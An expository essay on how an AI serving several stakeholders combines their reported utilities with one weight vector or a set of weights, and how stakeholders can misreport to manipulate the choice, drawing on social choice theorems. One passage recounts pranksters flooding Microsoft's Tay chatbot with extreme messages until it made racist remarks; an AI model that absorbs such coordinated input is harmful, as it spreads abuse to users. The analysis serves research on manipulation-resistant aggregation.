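# Ranges of welfare weights and strategic misreporting to an altruistic AI

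## How an AI turns reported utilities into a choice, with one weight vector or many

An AI system often acts for several people at once. A scheduling program may serve a whole office, and a chatbot answers millions of users from a single set of learned parameters. When these people want different things, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. Social choice theory, a branch of economics that developed around voting and welfare, studies that problem. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, which takes the preferences of everyone affected and returns a decision.

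In the simplest version, each such person, or stakeholder, reports a number for every option to show how much they value it. The AI multiplies each stakeholder's numbers by a welfare weight, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Stakeholders who understand the procedure may report false numbers to influence the choice. How well this works could depend on whether the AI uses one fixed set of weights or considers a range of weights. No published study appears to make exactly this comparison, but parts of it are covered in social choice theory, research on training AI from human feedback, and mechanism design (the branch of economics that looks for rules that still work when people act strategically).

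### Reports, weights and a sum

Some AI designers already use a procedure of this kind, such as the one for allocating donor hearts described in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). The procedure elicits from each stakeholder a vector of how much each feature of an outcome matters to them, rescales every vector to length one, and takes the plain average, so every stakeholder has the same weight. The allocation policy then maximises that average.

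Most AI training involves nothing so explicit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting a language model to people's judgements, annotators compare pairs of answers and the developer pools the comparisons. Nobody writes down a weight for anyone. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that this largely sidesteps the social choice question, and they put an explicit weighted sum in its place. If $r_i(x)$ is the utility that stakeholder $i$ reports for option $x$, and $w_i$ is that stakeholder's weight, the total is

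$$S_w(x)=\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x), \qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The usual justification for adding up weighted utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) restates and extends. Suppose that society and each of its members rank lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If society also weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does, the weights can all be zero or positive. The theorem does not determine which weights to use.

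An AI must choose between two options, X and Y, for two stakeholders, Ann and Ben. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ann values X at 0.6 and Y at 0.4, while Ben values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.7. With a weight of 0.5 on each person, Y has the higher total. If Ann instead uses a scale from 0 to 10 and reports 6 and 4, X wins by 3.1 to 2.35, even though her preferences, including which gambles she would accept, haven't changed. Ann's and Ben's choices don't reveal how many of her units equal one of his. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) begins from a 1957 remark by Luce and Raiffa that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which two people could both measure their utilities.

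A weight therefore both converts one person's units into another's and expresses how much that person ought to count. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, list reasons to count people unequally: entitlements, priority levels, or the number of people a stakeholder represents. Bachmann and colleagues would leave such decisions to a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. But whether weights are equal depends on how each person's utility is scaled, and *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) states that direct comparisons of weights are meaningless without a normalisation of utilities.

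The planner can impose a scale, as the heart-transplant procedure does, but this is a substantive decision that can determine the winner. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives an example with two groups, in which 90% of the first group like option a and 70% of the second dislike it. If every like counts +1 and every dislike −1, the total for a is 0.4. If the second group feels three times as strongly, the total falls to −0.4 and option b wins.

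Rescaling each person's reports by their own highest and lowest numbers also lets a change in the numbers for one option affect how two others compare. Hall and colleagues give an example that uses costs instead of utilities. Two options tie until the two agents' costs for a third option change, which widens the ranges that the rule divides by and breaks the tie. A stakeholder could exploit this. Ann and Ben's reports do not affect their scale, which is fixed in advance from 0 to 1.

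### One weight vector or a set of them

A single exact weight therefore looks more precise than anyone can defend, but rough comparisons can be defensible. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Amartya Sen's rhetorical question whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Anyone can answer it without knowing the exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and a Roman's misery. Sen proposed treating the weight vector as an unknown member of a set and accepting whatever rankings hold throughout the set. This ranks more pairs of options than the Pareto criterion, which ranks options only where no stakeholder objects, but fewer than a full utilitarian sum. Caradonna and Raines also arrive at a range, by working out when a group's utilities can share a common unit. They find that several units may qualify, and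 that the resulting sums generally rank the options differently. Choosing one unit then requires some further judgement; otherwise, the AI keeps them all.

Three kinds of agent follow. A fixed-weight agent has one weight vector $w$ and picks the option with the highest $S_w(x)$. The other two hold an admissible set $W$, the set of weight vectors they regard as permissible. Under the maximin rule, the AI scores each option by the admissible weights least favourable to it and picks the option with the best such score:

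$$\text{choose } x \text{ to maximise } \min_{w\in W} S_w(x).$$

Under the unanimity rule, the AI ranks one option above another only if every admissible weight vector does:

$$x \text{ ranks above } y \iff S_w(x)>S_w(y)\ \text{ for all } w\in W.$$

The unanimity rule can leave two options unranked, so an AI that follows it needs a fallback. The simplest is a default option, which is whatever happens if the AI does not act. The AI keeps the default unless the rule ranks another option above it. Unanimity here means agreement among weight vectors, not among people, so the rule may rank Y above X even if Ann objects.

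Decision theorists know both rules from a different problem. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) study someone who faces uncertain events and cannot settle on one probability distribution. The formulas are the same if stakeholders replace events and welfare weights replace probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues interpret the unanimity rule as covering the choices one can prove right to others, and the maximin rule as a way of completing it when a decision has to be made anyway. The two rules never conflict. If X beats Y at every admissible weight, then X beats Y at the weight where X does worst, and Y's worst score is no higher than its score at that weight.

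The maximin rule adds caution. In the original setting, it favours a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is better under every probability distribution in the set. In the welfare setting, the counterpart of a certain outcome is an option that all stakeholders value equally, since changing the weights cannot change its score. So a maximin agent leans towards options with evenly spread utilities. Gilboa and colleagues concede that many people find worst-case evaluation too extreme, and mention milder completions that use only part of the set.

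For Ann and Ben, the fixed weights are 0.5 each, and the admissible set lets Ann's weight run from 0.3 to 0.7, with Ben taking the rest. One unit of Ann's reported utility is therefore worth between 3/7 and 7/3 of a unit of Ben's. Because there are two people and the range is centred on one half, the maximin score simplifies to three fifths of the average utility plus two fifths of the lower one. A narrower range moves the score towards the average. If Ann's weight could run from 0 to 1, only the lower utility would count, which is the maximin principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off person. The rule here uses the least favourable weights rather than looking for the worst-off person, so it matches the Rawlsian principle only at that extreme.

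The maximin rule also requires stronger comparisons of utility between people. Adding a constant to all of Ann's utilities raises every option's total by the same amount at any given weight, so the fixed-weight and unanimity rankings don't change. The maximin ranking can change, because the rule may score X and Y at different weights, where the constant adds different amounts. In the terms of Hall and colleagues, a weighted sum requires only comparable differences in utility between people, while the maximin rule also requires comparable levels, meaning that it must make sense to say that Ann is better off under X than Ben is.

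An AI may be unsure about people's utilities as well as about the weights. Asking Ann more questions can help establish whether she values X at 0.6 or at 0.5, but no questions about her own tastes will show how much her gain should count against Ben's loss. Danan and colleagues allow for both kinds of uncertainty in one theorem, in which society's preferences rest on a set of weighted sums whose weights and individual utility functions may both vary. If every individual has a complete ranking, as Ann and Ben do, only the weights need to vary. If both vary, the weights allowed can depend on which utility functions are used. Danan and colleagues construct an example in which a high weight for the first person goes with one version of the second person's utility and a low weight goes with another, and swapping the pairings gives sums outside the set.

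The boundary is unclear in one case, because doubt about the unit in which Ann reports her utilities has the same effect as doubt about her weight. Doubt about whether she prefers X to Y can't be restated as doubt about her weight. In the example, Ann and Ben know their own utilities exactly, and the AI learns about those utilities only from their reports. The AI already has its admissible set of weights before they report.

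### The choice when everyone tells the truth

If Ann and Ben both report truthfully, the totals at the two ends of the range and in the middle are these:

| Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Total for X | Total for Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The fixed-weight agent uses only the middle row and picks Y, by 0.55 to 0.40. The maximin agent compares the lowest figure in each column. These are 0.32 for X, when Ann's weight is lowest, and 0.49 for Y, when it is highest, so this agent also picks Y. Under unanimity, Y has to win in every row and at every weight in between. Y's lead is $0.5-0.7w$, where $w$ is Ann's weight, which is positive for $w$ below $5/7$, or about 0.714. The admissible set stops just short of that point, so the unanimity rule picks Y too. If the set had reached 0.72,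 the rule would have left X and Y unranked, and the choice would have depended on the default option.

All three agents therefore choose Y. Ben is content with that choice, but Ann values Y at 0.4 and X at 0.6, so she would gain 0.2 if a false report could get the AI to choose X.

### Lies, and what makes a rule easy to manipulate

Ann can misreport by giving X a higher number than she believes it deserves, or Y a lower one. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe a similar temptation for people whose behaviour teaches a robot to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares about their own payoff rather than the sum, so a calculating participant will act as if they like or dislike something more than they do.

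A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can ever gain this way. Write $f$ for the rule, $u_i$ for the true utilities of stakeholder $i$, $r_i'$ for any false report and $r_{-i}$ for what everyone else reports. Strategyproofness requires

$$u_i\big(f(u_i,\,r_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ u_i\big(f(r_i',\,r_{-i})\big)$$

for every stakeholder, every true utility function, every false report and every combination of reports from the others. Wojtowicz and colleagues give an equivalent picture. Under a strategyproof rule each person in effect faces a menu that the others' reports have fixed, and always receives their favourite item on it. The definition needs a rule that returns a choice. The unanimity rule on its own returns a ranking with gaps in it, so the question of strategyproofness arises only once a default option, or some other way of choosing, fills the gaps.

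The standard is demanding because one beneficial lie in one situation is enough to violate it. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, point out that a liar who does not know the other reports usually takes a risk, because the same lie can help or hurt depending on what the others report. They grade rules by how many other people's reports a cautious liar would have to know before a lie became both beneficial and safe. In a two-person case like Ann's, that means knowing Ben's report or guessing it well.

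Most interesting rules are not strategyproof, so people compare them by saying that one is "easier to manipulate" than another. That phrase covers three separate questions: whether a lie can benefit the liar at all, how large the lie must be, and how much it harms others. A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another. Ann's reports have to stay between 0 and 1, so if a rule responds only to huge exaggerations, some of the lies she would need are not allowed. But a lie that does change the choice may harm Ben just as much as it would under a rule that responds to smaller exaggerations.

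*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing measures of manipulation into three kinds: how hard it is to manipulate a vote, how much the liar gains and how often the chance arises. It treats the liar's gain separately from the loss of welfare. Its own measure is the number of extra truthful copies of a voter needed, in the worst case, to do as well for that voter as the best lie. Under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, this is the number of candidates minus two, however many people vote. Under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate each round, it is the number of voters minus one.

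We can measure Ann's lie in the same way. With equal weights for everybody, adding one more truthful Ann would still leave Y ahead, by 0.50 to 0.47, while adding two would put X ahead, by 0.50 to 0.475. Any lie that wins X for her under fixed weights therefore has the same effect as adding two truthful Anns.

*Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) compared a numerical measure of welfare under sincere voting and when one voter manipulates, and found in simulations that manipulation usually lowers it. The loss may still be small. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) explains that a lie can normally tip the result only towards an option that already had a reasonable chance of winning, and under rules that maximise welfare such an option cannot be much worse than the honest winner. It also notes that assessing the loss requires some measure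 of social welfare. This is a problem for an AI with a set of weights, because each weighting gives a different measure. If Ann lied to get X, the weighted total would fall by 0.15 at equal weights, by 0.29 if her proper weight were 0.3, and by 0.01 if it were 0.7, although Ben would lose 0.5 on his own scale in every case.

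## How an agent with fixed weights is manipulated

### How large the lie must be

If a stakeholder raises the number they report for an option by one unit, a fixed-weight agent's total for that option rises by the stakeholder's weight. The increase is the same however well off the stakeholder is and whatever anyone else has reported.

When Ann and Ben are honest, Y leads by 0.15. Ann's weight is 0.5, so to get X she has to widen the gap between her two numbers by more than 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. She can report X above 0.9 when she really values it at 0.6, or report Y below 0.1 when she really values it at 0.4. She can also split the exaggeration, for instance by reporting X at 0.8 and Y at 0.25. The agent compares totals, so a point of overstating X does exactly as much for her as a point of understating Y. In general,

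$$\text{exaggeration needed} \;>\; \frac{S_w(Y)-S_w(X)}{w_{\text{Ann}}},$$

where the totals are the honest ones.

A higher weight for Ann shrinks Y's lead and makes each point of exaggeration count for more. If her fixed weight were 0.7, an exaggeration of about 0.014 would be enough to get X. At 0.3 she would need 0.97, but a scale from 0 to 1 leaves her room for only 0.8 (0.4 upwards on X and 0.4 downwards on Y). Against an honest Ben, she can get X by lying only if her weight is above one third.

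### Unlimited, bounded and rescaled reports

If the AI accepts any number at all, Ann can make X win by reporting a large enough number for it. A report of 1,000 will do unless her weight is tiny, in which case she can report a million. One liar among honest people can therefore dictate the outcome. With two liars, each can always beat the other's number with a bigger one, so neither has a best report. Fickinger and colleagues discuss a real case with some of these features: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters trained it to make racist remarks by sending it a great many extreme messages. The extreme messages resemble exaggeration, while their number had much the same effect as giving the pranksters a larger weight.

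A fixed scale limits the damage misreporting can do, but makes the best lie easy to find. With two options, Ann should report her favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Ben can protect himself by doing the same, and then X and Y tie at 0.5 each. Once both exaggerate fully, the agent learns which option each prefers but not how strongly, and its weighted sum becomes a weighted vote. With more options, it still never hurts to report one's favourite at 1 and one's least favourite at 0, so only the numbers in between take any thought.

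According to *Overstating*, people who vote strategically on such a scale always exaggerate in the equilibria of large elections with several candidates, and different voting rules then have the same equilibria. With few voters they need not exaggerate, although a finer scale still makes little difference to who can win. According to *Preference Intensity Representation*, two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they allow the same extreme ballots, up to a change of scale.

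The AI can remove the easiest lies by rescaling everyone's reports so that each person's best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0. It then adds up the rescaled numbers, a method that *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) calls range voting. With two options, this reduces to a majority vote, which is strategyproof. But in the example it turns Y's lead of 0.15 into a tie, because the AI no longer takes into account that Ben cares more about the choice than Ann does.

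Adding a third option, even one that nobody wants, can bring back a useful lie that rescaling had ruled out. Suppose Ann and Ben both value an option Z at 0. After rescaling, Ann's values are 1 for X and 0.67 for Y, and Ben's are 0.29 for X and 1 for Y. Y wins, with a weighted total of 0.83 to X's 0.64. If Ann reports that Y is also worth 0, Y's total falls to 0.50 and X wins. Any report for Y below about 0.17 on the original scale would have the same effect.

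Lies that still work after rescaling are mostly about options in the middle of a person's ranking. Ann may understate a strong rival to her favourite, or overstate a tolerable option to keep out a worse one. Which lie helps depends on which options are close to winning, so she now has to know something about other people's reports.

### Why no informative rule fully escapes

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in papers from 1973 and 1975, that this problem is general. Gibbard states the result precisely in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). Under any rule that picks one option from people's rankings without using chance, either someone can sometimes gain by lying, or one person always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes, or there are at most two possible outcomes. The theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking of the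 options and that there are no payments.

Suppose Ann and Ben report their rankings of three options, X, Y and Z, to a strategyproof rule under which any of the three can win. Such a rule never picks an option if both people prefer the same alternative to it. Let Ann rank X first, Y second and Z last, while Ben ranks Y first, X second and Z last. The rule has to pick X or Y. Suppose it picks X, and Ben then moves X to the bottom, so that his ranking is Y, Z, X. The rule can't switch to Y, because Ben would then have gained by reporting this ranking when his true one was Y, X, Z. It can't switch to Z either, because both people prefer Y. So X still wins, although Ben now likes it least. If another report from Ben could change the result, he would gain by lying, so X wins whatever he reports. Ann can therefore always secure X. Ben can't have the same power over another option, because only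 one option can win. Repeating the argument for Y and Z shows that Ann is a dictator. If the rule had picked Y at the start, the dictator would be Ben.

Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't help. A strategyproof rule in effect offers Ann a menu, and her ranking alone determines which item she gets from it. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that the theorem also covers rules that use numerical reports.

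Gibbard's 1977 paper examines whether using chance to choose outcomes can prevent manipulation. It gives three examples of strategyproof lotteries, which Gibbard calls unattractive. One draws a ballot at random and adopts the first choice on it. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. The third tosses a coin to decide which of these methods to use. Gibbard proves that every strategyproof lottery based on strict rankings is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one person's ranking or allow only two outcomes.

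The proof relies on the fact that if Ann swaps two neighbouring options in her ranking, only the chances of those two may change, and the one she moved up must not become less likely. Otherwise, for some set of utilities that fits her ranking, she would gain by lying. If the lottery must also never choose an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, the only possible rule is a random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding alone.

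*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) shows that if a strategyproof lottery must treat everyone alike and adopt any option that everyone puts first, it must give each person an equal chance of deciding. The AI then has to randomise whenever two people have different favourites. For Ann and Ben, it would toss a coin between X and Y, giving an expected total of 0.475 at equal weights, compared with 0.55 if it simply chose Y.

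Gibbard's theorem on lotteries left open whether an AI could do better by using both chance and numerical utilities. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished paper that it mostly can't. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. It assumes at least three options, a unique favourite for each person, utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and people who compare lotteries by expected utility. Under these assumptions, any strategyproof rule that always adopts a unanimous favourite must be a random dictatorship.

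Suppose Ann's favourite is X and Ben's is Y, but Ben likes X almost as much. Ben could get X for certain by claiming it as his favourite, so to keep him honest the rule must put almost all the probability on X and Y. How the rule divides that probability cannot depend on Ann's stated intensities, because she would then state whichever intensities gave X the larger share. The rest of the proof extends the same division to all pairs of favourites and shows that a third option has no chance of being chosen. An erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2008) replaced the argument for one step, which had swapped the order of two limits without justification.

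Random dictatorship can miss good compromises. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 people who all have different favourites but share a second choice, which a random dictatorship will never pick. They also find that other strategyproof rules exist if utilities can't differ by less than some fixed amount. As that amount shrinks, however, where these rules converge, they converge to random dictatorship. Other rules are also possible without the guarantee that an option everyone ranks first will be chosen. For three options and many people, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen construct a truthful lottery that uses numerical reports and secures more than 66% of the highest possible total of rescaled utilities. They also prove that no truthful rule can guarantee 94%. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2014) show in *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* that a truthful rule which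 meets a mild continuity condition must ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another.

These theorems don't depend on how the rule chooses, so they apply whether the AI holds one weight vector or a set, and whether it uses the maximin rule or the unanimity rule with a default option. If the AI makes definite choices, can reach three or more outcomes and has no dictator, some stakeholder will sometimes gain by lying to it. Replacing fixed weights with a set can therefore change how manipulable the AI is and which lies it rewards, but it can't make the AI strategyproof.

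The theorems assume that lying has no penalty and that nobody checks reports. Payments would change the first assumption, and so would giving people a stake in their own reports, as Fickinger and colleagues propose for robots that learn from demonstrations. People who must live with the results of what they demonstrate lose something by pretending. In a voting model with three voters and three options, this reduced from one third to one ninth the share of possible utilities at which lying could benefit a voter. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) drop the second assumption in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*. Their rules come close to the highest total welfare by checking whether a few selected people have told the truth. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of options but doesn't depend on the number of participants.

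### Ways to measure manipulability

The most direct measure of manipulability is the largest amount that anyone can gain by lying. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) uses the incentive ratio, which is the largest factor by which a person can increase their utility by lying instead of being honest. Lying takes effort and information, so a low ratio may be enough to discourage it. Lederer studies rules that combine several rankings into one, and finds that the ratio has no upper limit for rules that award points by position. For a rule that orders options by the worst position anyone gives them, the ratio is the number of options minus two, if there are at least four options.

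Ann gains 0.2, the difference between her utilities of 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. The difference is a better measure for this comparison than the ratio, which is 1.5, because adding 1 to both utilities would lower the ratio to 1.14 without changing her preferences. Under equal fixed weights and a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible gain is close to 1. It arises if Ann values X at nearly 1 and Y at 0, and Ben reports honestly and prefers Y very slightly more strongly than Ann prefers X.

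Another measure is how often a profitable lie exists. Suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities for two options are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They disagree half the time, and whenever they do, the loser can reverse the choice by reporting 1 for their preferred option and 0 for the other, provided the other person is honest. A profitable lie therefore exists in half of all cases. For rules based on rankings of three or more options, *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) proves that profitable lies can't be extremely rare unless the rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate. The guaranteed frequency is tiny, with a factor of 10^39 in the denominator, but it shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. Both results assume random preferences, and real stakeholders may agree more or less often.

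Another measure is whether a profitable lie is safe. Hartman and colleagues call a lie safe if it sometimes helps the liar and never hurts them, whatever the others report. Under fixed weights and a fixed scale, reporting X at 1 and Y at 0 is safe for Ann because it can only move the choice towards X, so she doesn't need to know anything about Ben's report.

Hartman and colleagues prove a similar result for dividing up goods. Suppose an AI gives each good to whoever reports the highest value for it, which maximises the total if the value of a bundle is the sum of its parts. Suppose also that reports have an upper limit and that the AI breaks ties separately for each good. A stakeholder can then safely report the maximum for everything, since winning an unwanted good does no harm. If all the other reports for a good are below the stakeholder's true value, the stakeholder wins it with or without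 exaggerating. If the highest of them is between the true value and the maximum, the stakeholder wins a good they would have lost by reporting honestly. If someone else has also reported the maximum, the stakeholder at least ties.

This lie is no longer safe if each person's reports must add up to the same total. With at least three goods, raising one number means lowering another, and the liar may lose a good they wanted. But a lie can be safe again if the liar knows just one other person's report. If Ann knows that Ben has reported more than her true value for every good except one, she loses nothing by putting her whole total on that one.

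Hartman and colleagues also suggest that a small chance of random dictatorship could make all lies risky in an ordinary vote, where lying means naming a false favourite. That risk wouldn't deter Ann from exaggerating, because she still names her true favourite, X.

People could find some lies by looking only at extreme cases. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill call a rule "not obviously manipulable" if honesty does at least as well as any lie when comparing their best cases, and also when comparing their worst cases. Under fixed weights, whether Ann has an obvious lie depends on her weight. If it is above five sixths, honesty guarantees her X, so she has no reason to lie. If it is between one half and five sixths, reporting 1 and 0 guarantees her X, while honesty could leave her with Y, so the lie is obvious. If it is below one half, the same lie is still safe, but it isn't obvious because she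 could end up with either option whether she lies or not.

Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, considers this test too lenient for voting, because even the notoriously manipulable Borda count passes it. Ikeda asks instead whether someone who expects the worst outcome they could get by being honest can avoid it by lying. Plurality voting and the Borda count both fail this stricter test. A rule under which each voter in effect votes against one option passes if there are enough voters, at least five for three options. The fixed-weight agent fails, because Y is Ann's worst outcome and she avoids it by lying.

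The remaining measure is the loss to others. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) describes a version introduced by Simina Brânzei and colleagues: the welfare of the winner under honest voting minus the welfare of the worst winner that strategic voting can produce. This difference can be negative. Ianovski and colleagues describe simulations by Lehtinen in which strategic voting often improved the outcome. Under plurality voting, it raised the chance of electing the candidate with the highest total welfare from about 35% to as much as 95%. Voters with strong preferences were more likely to vote strategically, so the votes partly reflected strength of preference, which the ballots could not record directly.

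A fixed-weight agent can't benefit in this way, because it already collects intensities and picks the option with the highest weighted total when everyone is honest. If its weights are right, no lie can improve on that choice. A single liar can lower the weighted total by at most the liar's weight times the amount of exaggeration, because the lie can't overturn a larger lead. When Ann exaggerates by just over 0.3 at a weight of 0.5, the total falls by 0.15.

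## Maximin over the weights: overstating pays less, understating pays more

### The two-person formula

Because a maximin agent scores each option at its least favourable weights, it may use different weights for different options. Suppose Ann's weight can lie anywhere from $0.5-d$ to $0.5+d$, and Ben has the rest. If Ann reports $a$ for an option and Ben reports $b$, the total when Ann's weight is $w$ is

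$$wa+(1-w)b=\frac{a+b}{2}+\left(w-\tfrac12\right)(a-b).$$

Only the second term depends on the weight. If Ann reports more than Ben, this term is lowest when her weight is lowest. If she reports less than Ben, it is lowest when her weight is highest. In both cases it equals minus $d$ times the gap between the two reports, so the option's maximin score is

$$V(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}-d\,|a-b|.$$

The AI gives a weight of $0.5-d$ to the report of whoever seems better off under the option, and $0.5+d$ to the report of whoever seems worse off. In the running example $d$ is 0.2, so these weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The AI relies only on the reports, so a stakeholder who lies about an option may also change which stakeholder the AI treats as worse off.

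Raising a report still never lowers an option's score, so Ann should lie in the same directions as before, upwards for options she wants and downwards for their rivals. But while each point of exaggeration always changes an option's score by 0.5 under equal fixed weights, here it changes the score by 0.3 when Ann's report for the option is above Ben's and by 0.7 when it is below.

### How the set determines the welfare rule

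In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins (2023) works out which welfare rules come from which sets of weights. Cousins starts from Rawls's thought experiment about designing a society without knowing one's own place in it, and turns it into a game in which an adversary sees the design and then assigns the designer a place. If the adversary can choose any place, the designer should make the worst place as good as possible. If the adversary has to use a lottery over places from a limited list, each lottery is in effect a weight vector, and the list is the admissible set.

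| Admissible set | Resulting rule | What one point of Ann's report is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One weight vector | Weighted sum | Her weight |
| All weight vectors | Lowest report | 1 if hers is the lowest, otherwise 0 |
| All vectors that respect a floor under each weight | Mix of weighted average and lowest report | Her floor, plus all the weight left over if hers is the lowest |
| All reorderings of one vector | Generalized Gini rule | Depends on her rank, and most if hers is the lowest |

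A generalized Gini rule sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the first, the next largest to the second, and so on.

Adding every average of the vectors in a set doesn't change the maximin scores, because a weighted total is always lowest at one of the extremes. An AI that allows only the weights 0.3 and 0.7 for Ann therefore behaves exactly like one that also allows everything in between. Cousins also proves the converse, that two sets can't give the same rule if they still differ after all their averages are added.

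With only Ann and Ben, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 fits both of the last two rows, because it puts a floor of 0.3 under each weight and has the same extremes as the two orderings of (0.3, 0.7). With more people, the ways of extending this range can differ enormously. Suppose 100 people start with equal weights and each keeps 60% of their weight as a floor, as Ann and Ben do. Everyone has a weight of at least 0.006, and the remaining 0.4 goes to whoever reports the lowest utility. That person's report gets a weight of 0.406, about 68 times anyone else's.

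Another way to extend the range is to require that nobody's weight be more than 7/3 times anybody else's. For two people, this also gives weights from 0.3 to 0.7. For 100 people, a low report counts at most 7/3 times as much as a high one, and nobody's weight can exceed about 0.023. The first set greatly rewards a false claim to be the worst-off person, while this one rewards it only modestly.

### Ann's lies about X and Y

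With honest reports, X scores 0.32 and Y scores 0.49. Ann is better off than Ben under X, so each point she adds to her report for X raises its score by only 0.3. Even if she reports X at 1, its score rises only to 0.44, and the agent still chooses Y. The fixed-weight agent would have switched to X once she reported it above 0.9.

Understating Y works better. Ann is worse off than Ben under Y, so each point she takes off her reported welfare lowers Y's score by 0.7. Y's score falls below 0.32 once she reports less than about 0.157, an understatement of about 0.243. With the fixed-weight agent, she needs an understatement of 0.3. Combining the two lies also works if 0.3 times the overstatement of X plus 0.7 times the understatement of Y exceeds 0.17.

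A wider range of weights strengthens both effects:

| Ann's admissible weights | Overstating X alone | Understating Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | Works above 0.90 | Works below 0.10 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Works above 0.94 | Works below 0.12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Only a tie, at 1 | Works below 0.13 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Fails | Works below 0.16 |
| 0 to 1 | Fails | Works below 0.20 |

This pattern depends on Ann being better off than Ben under her favourite option and worse off than him under his. That is common when people want different things, but not guaranteed. Suppose Ann and Ben value X at 0.3 and 0.5, and Y at 0.2 and 0.9. Ann is worse off under both options, so her reports get a weight of 0.7 for both. Y wins by 0.41 to 0.36, and Ann can reverse the result by overstating X by just over 0.07. Under equal fixed weights she would have to overstate it by 0.3. A person who is worse off under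 every option can therefore change the result with a smaller lie of either kind than under equal weights, while a person who is better off under every option needs a larger one.

With two options, the set of weights doesn't change how often someone can gain by lying. If Ann reports 1 for her favourite and 0 for the other, her favourite scores at least 0.3 and the other at most 0.3. She can therefore reverse any choice she dislikes, unless Ben's reports are the exact opposite of hers and produce a tie. The same is true for Ben. If their utilities are random, as in the earlier calculation for fixed weights, one of them can still gain by lying in half of all cases. Ann also still gains 0.2 when X replaces Y.

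The set of weights does make it easier for Ben to counter Ann's misreporting. If Ann reports Y at 0.15, X wins 0.32 to 0.315. Ben can reverse this by reporting X at 0.19 instead of his true value of 0.2, because he is the worse-off person under X and his report has a weight of 0.7 there.

When Ann's lie succeeds, Ben loses 0.5, as he does under fixed weights. The true maximin score falls by 0.17, and the lowest true utility falls from 0.4 (Ann's under Y) to 0.2 (Ben's under X). The lie makes the AI choose X even though Y has the higher honest total at every admissible weight. In general, a liar can lower the true maximin score by at most 0.7 per point of misreporting, compared with 0.5 for the weighted total under equal fixed weights.

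### General complaint

A maximin agent also rewards a lie that has no effect on a fixed-weight agent. Ann can subtract the same amount from the welfare she reports for each option, in effect claiming to be badly off whatever happens. This lowers all of a fixed-weight agent's totals equally, so its ranking stays the same, but it can change a maximin agent's ranking.

Suppose Ben values Y at 0.6 instead of 0.7, so that Y is worth (0.4, 0.6). With honest reports, Y wins by 0.46 to 0.32. If Ann subtracts 0.4 from both her reports, X becomes (0.2, 0.2) and scores 0.20, while Y becomes (0, 0.6) and scores 0.18. X now wins, even though Ann still reports truthfully how much she prefers X to Y.

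The complaint works by changing the weight the AI uses to score X. When Ann is honest, the AI gives her a weight of 0.3 when scoring X, where she is better off than Ben, and 0.7 when scoring Y. Once her reports are no higher than Ben's for any option, the AI can score every option at 0.7, her highest admissible weight. It then chooses exactly as it would if her weight were fixed at 0.7. At that weight, X beats the new Y by 0.48 to 0.46 even when Ann reports honestly.

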